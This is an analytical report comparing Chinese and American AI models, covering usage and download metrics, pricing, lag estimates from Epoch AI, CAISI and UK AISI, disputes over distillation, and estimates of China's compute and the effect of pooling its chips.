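Download totals don't measure how many people use a model. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it for a million customers may be counted only once.

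Totals also depend on who counts. Business Standard reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand had counted for a much longer period. Lambert and Brand tracked only about 1,500 main language models, which may explain much of the difference. Alibaba says developers have made more than 300,000 versions of Qwen, while Hugging Face's autumn report puts the number at over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

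OpenRouter measures how much text models process, which is closer to actual use. Chinese models averaged only 11% of its traffic in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. They overtook American models around 19 March 2026 and have led almost every day since, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). Free Chinese models made up about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic, so paid models accounted for most of this growth.

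The 53% in the table is probably a minimum, because it appears to count only the Chinese models near the top of the ranking, while many smaller ones share the rest of the traffic. Chinese developers' traffic on OpenRouter is also less concentrated when measured by tokens than by requests. In the week of 5 to 11 October, one Xiaomi model had 6.7% of all tokens, one from StepFun had 5.1% and one from Tencent had 4.8%, based on figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. All Chinese developers outside the top three together had only about 5% of requests that week.

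However, OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its customers can switch models freely, which favours cheap ones. JDN points out that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud provider. OpenAI never had the highest monthly usage on OpenRouter in the year JDN studied, even though ChatGPT has around a billion users.

### Prices and revenue

Chinese models cost much less than American ones of similar ability. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81, according to Luong. The gap can be wider for particular tasks. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with Claude's $50. However, a customer who also needs help with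 harder work might still prefer Claude.

An OpenRouter employee quoted by The Decoder said Chinese open models usually save 60% to 90%. The price per token isn't the whole cost, because some models use more tokens than others to finish the same task. But the savings are large enough to change what companies buy. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars.

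High usage has not brought Chinese labs high revenue. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A tenth of the American companies' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2.7 billion, while Huxiu's August estimate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot was about $2 billion for a whole year. Both estimates can be right only if most of the Chinese revenue comes from larger companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from their cloud computing and advertising revenue.

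In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that keeping models closed had made American companies far more successful commercially. Open weights probably do reduce what Chinese labs earn, since low prices and free copies limit how much they can charge. But closed weights don't guarantee high revenue. Among 34 top AI start-ups with combined annual revenue of nearly $80 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic took 89%, leaving about $9 billion for the other 32, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. If Chinese labs closed their models, they would probably still earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and they might lose many of their foreign users.

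### Xi Jinping and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time in July 2026. He called for open-source development and sharing, and presented AI as something that should benefit all countries. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and AI cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

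The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its reported founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. It aims to help developing countries gain skills, data and computing power.

Graylin and colleagues describe two views of the organisation. Critics see it as an attempt to set standards and make countries dependent on Chinese technology before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. Supporters point out that its plans closely match a fund the UN has proposed for the same purposes. Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intentions and with the supporters about the programme's content.

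Open models suit this policy because a country can run and adapt them without asking a Chinese company for permission. A government with few chips would still need somewhere to run them, and Chinese cloud companies are expanding in many of these markets. The organisation is too new to have measurably affected which models its members use.

Xi's support for openness doesn't commit China to publishing the weights of its best models. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, interprets it as a broader promise to share knowledge, infrastructure and resources. China could keep that promise by offering training, cheap cloud services and older open models, even if its labs stopped publishing their newest ones.

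## How far behind are Chinese models, and what keeps them close?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. The gap looks smaller on well-known coding and science tests and larger on private tests and in cyberattacks. Chinese labs stay this close with far less compute, partly because they learn from American models and methods. Without that help they might trail by more than a year, though that estimate relies on a rough conversion of compute into time.

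### How researchers measure a lag in months

A lag in months is usually the time since the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach today's American frontier. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast.

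Both measures use a single score for each model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models, then gives each model the score that best explains its results. This allows models to be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

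Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score available and finding the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal and averages the lag over all the days in the period.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September. The best American score was 156.2 from 5 February until 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6. So an American model passed Kimi K3's level about 4.4 months before it came out.

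A single release can change the lag by months. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scores 153.6. American models had passed that level 7.1 months earlier, in December 2025. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months overnight. By 1 September it had grown back to almost six months, because no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3. Published estimates therefore differ partly because they were made on different dates.

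### The main estimates

The first two estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, and the third comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The fourth comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fifth is from scaling01, and the last is another Epoch estimate, published in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

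| Date | Comparison | Method and sample | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Epoch's index, day by day | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Epoch's index, with an allowance for uncertain scores | 4 months on average |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and the American frontier | 16 benchmarks in five fields, 35 models | About 8 months |
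| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | 70 short cybersecurity tasks, plus simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch's comparison | 6 to 7 months |

The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The second row compares open with closed models, which in practice is close to comparing Chinese with US models.

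It is hard to say whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, however, UK AISI found that the gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed.

Epoch also gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves for a time. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the American lead to account for such delays.

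### Converting index points into months

Epoch measured the gap between open and closed models as four months, or eight index points. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about 6.9 months. Two features of Epoch's method explain most of the difference between four and 6.9 months.

The first is a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because benchmark results are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as equal, which makes the gap look shorter. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

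The second is that the frontier rises in steps, while the 6.9-month calculation assumes steady progress. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. The American frontier stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Epoch's stricter rule matches Kimi K2.6 to the frontier of 17 November, although a smooth line would have passed 151.6 some weeks earlier. Because the rule gives each match the latest possible date, it slightly understates the lag.

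The calculation also mixes data from May and September, and Epoch revised some scores in between, so 6.9 months is approximate. Six months is probably the better estimate of how long open models took to catch up. The four-month figure is the time until Epoch could no longer be confident they were behind.

### What Stanford's 2.7% gap means

Stanford HAI's 2026 report describes the leading American model as 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one, but the percentage has no useful meaning. It comes from Elo scores, a chess rating system used here to rank models by having people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The gap was 39 points, which is 2.7% of a score of about 1,444.

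Only differences between Elo scores matter, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any model or any comparison. The useful calculation converts the difference into a chance of winning:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56% of comparisons, which is a small but real advantage. Converting that advantage into months requires knowing how quickly the best Elo score rises. The percentage also reflects what people like in an answer, and they may not notice when one model is much better at difficult work.

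### DeepSeek V4 on public and private tests

DeepSeek's own results made V4-Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found V4-Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
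| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

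The models are close on the first three tests, which are public. Several models score above 90% on mathematics and science, so these tests no longer separate strong models well. V4-Pro falls far behind on the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

CAISI combines the results using a simple statistical model from educational testing, which assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), or 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

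CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch's index also supports the eight-month figure. V4-Pro scores 149.2 on that index, just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

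But CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4-Pro probably overstates how far China as a whole was behind. Although CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores almost two points higher on Epoch's index. American models had passed Kimi K2.6's level only five months before its release.

### Kimi K3: close on some tests, far behind on others

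Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at its release. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded the week of the release, staff writer Aqib Zakaria suggested that China might be closer to a model like Anthropic's Mythos than people thought.

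The choice of tests explains part of this success. According to scaling01, 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath, Epoch's difficult mathematics benchmark, than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

Kimi K3's lag also depends on the index. scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis score at the time, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's index a better measure of general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis score.

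A week after the release, the British and American governments published a joint test of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading American models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

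In the other part, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

This was a much worse result than UK AISI's range of four to seven months might suggest. UK AISI had matched GLM-5.2 with American models from November 2025 and February 2026, and had warned that its findings did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 evidently had not repeated it by July. But the joint test was small, and a score of 32.2% against 76.2% cannot be converted into a number of months. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test compared what the models can do, not what the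 public versions allow. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A forecast by scaling01 gives a longer gap, with Chinese models matching Mythos Preview's general ability around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The forecast extends a straight line through past Chinese releases, and its 90% range runs from late December 2026 to June 2027.

### The newest figures

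By November 2026 the gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In July, Kimi K3 had been third on the same index.

These two results are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. One change added a test of how often models invent facts, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. American companies also released much stronger models in the autumn. An 18-point gap is large under any method, but it doesn't show how much further behind China fell after July.

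Estimates in months changed less. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open-weight models three to six months behind. Epoch's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 gave six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours estimated six and a half in December. Tom's Hardware also mentions a forecast that the lag could reach nine months if American companies succeed in restricting distillation while Chinese labs run short of chips.

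Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people constantly describe China as catching up, although it is always months behind on general benchmarks. The way the lag changed around Kimi K3 helps explain this. A strong Chinese release attracts attention and shortens the lag for a while, then the next American releases lengthen it again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of doing

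Distillation is the most disputed form of fast following. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission, which breaks the rival's terms of use. The technique itself is ordinary. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it.

OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges between its models and the Chinese labs it accused. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax made roughly 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding.

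Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba, mostly about software engineering and long tasks. Both times, a single company accounted for about four-fifths of the total. An agent may exchange many messages to finish one programming task, so the number of tasks was probably far smaller.

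OpenAI says that its defences have cut the rate at which its own testers recover a model's hidden reasoning from 54% of attempts to less than 1%. Anthropic says that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, or about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate.

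### How Chinese labs and officials respond

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends the practice, objecting that American labs are treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft. China has also begun to argue that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

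Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects more narrowly that Americans blame the whole country for what Anthropic first accused three labs of doing. ByteDance is evidence that labs differ. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House, and another said he expected distillation to help ByteDance approach Claude but not surpass it.

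Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because text from those chatbots is now common on the internet and ends up in ordinary training data. Anthropic's message counts are more direct evidence, but the company competes with the labs it accuses and wants Congress to act against them.

### How much does distillation help?

The argument that distillation matters a great deal starts with how much compute reinforcement learning requires. In this training, a model tries many approaches to a problem and is rewarded when it succeeds. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Through distillation, a student model can learn from another model's successful answers without repeating the search that produced them.

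Training on a stronger model's outputs can bring large gains. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek owned the stronger model and the model it trained was small, so the experiment didn't measure how much a very large model gains from the outputs of a rival's closed model.

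Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that people overstate distillation's importance. Labs mostly use distilled data as a starting point, before the reinforcement learning that produces the largest gains. Beren, whose own company, Zyphra, also distils, thinks Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper and easier than paying experts to write examples. China has enough experts to supply similar data if needed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, finding that distillation's benefits are uneven but can be very large for a skill that a lab hasn't yet learned to train for.

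These views can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning works poorly when a model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. Good starting examples could therefore save a lab a lot of compute, even if later training produces most of the final ability. This approach especially suits coding, since a lab can test the code it collects and discard whatever fails. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have relied on American models most for coding, and coding is also where they are closest to the frontier.

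The new restrictions should provide better evidence. If Anthropic's restrictions have cut the collected data by at least 90%, and if distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, the lag should widen in 2027. But Chinese labs are also losing access to American chips, which has reportedly led Z.ai to delay releases, so it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any change.

### Published research, proven methods and hiring

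Chinese labs would still learn from American ones without distillation. Researchers read rivals' papers and technical reports, and can sometimes work out a method from very little information. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months.

Knowing that something is possible also helps Chinese labs keep up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scores about four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch's index, though lower than the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. OpenAI had kept much of its method private, but other labs now knew that the approach was worth the effort.

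American successes also influence what Chinese labs try to build. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. The same article credits Chinese labs with important inventions, especially in making models more efficient, but argues that they mostly use these to build products like the American ones. It says a Chinese equivalent usually follows a major American release by four to six months, which fits the measured lag.

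Labs that wait also pay less for training materials. Frontier labs pay high prices for new specialist datasets and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Months later, sellers often offer the same products to others for much less. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits, gets the same training data for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

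People carry knowledge too, by changing jobs or talking to friends at other companies. Chinese labs can also draw on a large pool of researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. As more stay, fewer may bring home experience from American companies, though there is little evidence of how much Chinese labs gain by hiring from American ones. ChinaTalk lists theft of secrets or model weights as another way knowledge spreads, but doesn't estimate how much difference it makes.

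### How far behind would China be without fast following?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, roughly twice the measured lag, if they could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's main source was an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

1. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad.
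2. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. This figure draws on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.
4. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to what researchers measure.

ChinaTalk starts with a measured lag of six to seven months and adds back the time Chinese labs save by following US ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate, saying the gap could almost double without distillation.

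Converting compute into time is the weakest step. A 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months only if the frontier advances as fast as if compute grew about 13-fold a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 2.6 a year. Without better methods, a 16-fold advantage would be worth about 21 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumed in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth about 14 to 29 months.

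American companies' advantage in research compute may also be smaller than 16-fold, because they have many more paying customers and need a lot of compute to serve them. If it were eightfold, the Institute for Progress's conversion would give a lead of under ten months, and fast following would account for about three months.

ChinaTalk has reasons to think its own estimate is low. It believes that all forms of following combined are worth more than the 6.5 months attributed to distillation, and it adds two months for models that American labs haven't released. Adding both figures to Epoch's seven-month average gives more than 15 months.

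The lag may also be small because Chinese labs use their compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American labs can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. DeepSeek's methods do save memory and computation, but DeepSeek has published them, so American labs can use them too. Efficiency therefore probably helps China less than it would if the methods were secret.

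Stopping distillation alone would probably not push Chinese labs all the way back to 13 or 14 months behind. They would still have published research, cheaper training materials and their own researchers, and they could pay experts for some of the data they now collect from American models.

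## Would merging China's labs and pooling their chips make them stronger?

Giving one Chinese developer all the other labs' chips would, in theory, increase its compute by about as much as a year of growth. The actual gain would probably equal several months of growth, because the chips are of different types, are spread across many sites and are mostly used to serve users. A merger would also remove some of the rivalry that pushes each lab to improve. Two studies of older Chinese industries suggest that state aid works best when it goes to several productive companies rather than to a single national champion or many newcomers.

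### How much compute does each country have?

The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American labs have 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This is the most quoted figure, and 80,000 Hours presents it as a comparison of the two countries, but the gap between the countries' total stocks may be smaller. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours says the US now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, so that ratio has probably grown.

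Estimates of China's own stock differ by a factor of two or more.

| Estimate | China's stock, in millions of H100-equivalents | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.7 (range 1.8–4.8) | Adds up chip imports, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | Works back from how much AI people in China use |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 | Adds up the same kinds of supply, including about 1 million rented abroad |
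| Chinese official, end of September 2026 | 1.3 or 2.6 | Converted from a reported 2,592 exaflops |

The first two figures come from the two parts of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which were prepared separately, with no numbers shared until both were finished. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends heavily on the assumed share of chips in use. The second part estimates that China needs about 558,000 H100-equivalents for its AI work, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

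ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported the Institute for Progress figure, and 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reported the official one. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second or half as many 16-bit ones. The official total therefore equals 1.3 million H100s if it counts 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones. It probably leaves out chips rented abroad.

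Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers alone were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is more than any of these estimates for all of China in 2026, and the American companies have added much more since.

China compares much better on electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 gigawatts expected in the United States by the end of 2026. But most data centres don't hold advanced AI chips. Qian argues that Americans often overrate China because they mistake resources like these for useful capabilities.

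### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's compute from satellite images.

1. They identified the cooling units on each building and worked out how much heat these could remove. This showed how much power the computers inside could draw, because nearly all of it turns into heat.
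2. They set aside one part of the campus that had too little cooling for AI chips. Four buildings remained, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour and moving fans, and concluded that three of the four were running.
4. They used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the buildings contained, assuming four months between sale and installation.

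The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Both figures roughly support the power estimate.

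Horinger is also growing more slowly than its competitors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the record for compute at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site in early 2028 would have about four times as much compute as the largest today, and Horinger would have about 3% as much as that. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger today.

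The gap in training runs is larger than the available sites can explain. The largest known Chinese runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Horinger's chips could finish a run of that size in about a week and one the size of Grok 4's in about six months. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because a chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how well thousands of them work together. Still, a Chinese developer with Horinger to itself could probably train a much larger model than any known Chinese one. Part of the obstacle is that no developer has such a site to itself, which is the best argument for pooling.

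### What pooling would gain on paper

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American labs have 1,600 units of compute and Chinese labs have 100, and that the leading company in each country holds a quarter of its country's total. The leading American company has 400 units and the leading Chinese company has 25, a ratio of 16 to one. If the leading Chinese company took over every other Chinese lab's chips, it would have 100 units, and the ratio would fall to four to one.

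The gain can also be expressed as time. Let s be the leading Chinese company's share of the compute before pooling. Pooling multiplies its compute by 1/s. Let g be the number of times larger frontier training compute becomes each year. The time that ordinary growth would take to produce the same increase is:

years gained = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

With s = 0.25 and g = 4, China would gain exactly one year by pooling its chips. This would be a one-time gain, because no domestic chips would be left to add.

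Both numbers have sources, though neither source measures exactly the right thing. Everlyn and colleagues found that the largest internet or cloud company in China leases a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, or about a fifteenth of China's.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on compute at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last column of the table uses 13-fold growth a year, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's conversion of a 16-fold advantage into 13 months. That rate includes better methods as well as more chips, so it comes closest to measuring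 a lag between models.

| Leading company's share before pooling | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter (the invented example) | 18 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| A fifth (largest data centre tenant) | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| A fifteenth (DeepSeek) | 35 months | 23 months | 20 months | 13 months |

If China already has a company with a fifth of the chips, the fair comparison is with that company, even if DeepSeek has better researchers. Pooling would then improve model capability by about seven months, roughly all of the measured lag. The larger gains in the table are for companies that start with very little compute.

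Chinese labs already make up for much of their shortage of compute by distilling American models. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, the same increase that pooling provides in the invented example. The two gains overlap, because a lab that gets closer to the frontier with its own chips has less left to copy. It would therefore be wrong to subtract seven months from the lag and conclude that China would draw level.

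Smaller mergers would achieve much less. If three labs each had DeepSeek's share of China's compute, merging them would create a company with a fifth of the total. That would be three times what each lab had before, but only as much as the largest data centre tenant has. A merger of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai might therefore bring together excellent researchers without giving them an unusual number of chips.

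The gain would also be temporary. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expects China's stock to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a little less than double the present figure. If the leading American labs' compute grew three- or fourfold a year while China's doubled, the gap would widen by a factor of 1.5 to two each year. That would cancel out a fourfold gain in two to three and a half years.

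China's government could go further and take chips from companies that don't build leading models. The AI Futures Project put China's share of world compute at 15% and expected the largest American developer to have 15% to 20% in 2026 and 2027. By its figures, pooling all of China's compute would nearly close the gap, but it would mean shutting down most of the other AI services in China, from video recommendations to business software.

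### Why the real gain would be smaller

The formula ignores differences that keep chips from being interchangeable. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips also use different software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

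The Institute for Progress forecasts that about 65% of China's compute will come from American-designed chips at the end of 2027. Suppose a single training run could use only those chips. In the invented example, pooling would then take the Chinese leader from 25 units to 65 instead of 100, if all its own chips were American designs. With g = 4, the gain would fall from 12 months to about eight. Chinese chips would still be useful for smaller experiments and for running finished models.

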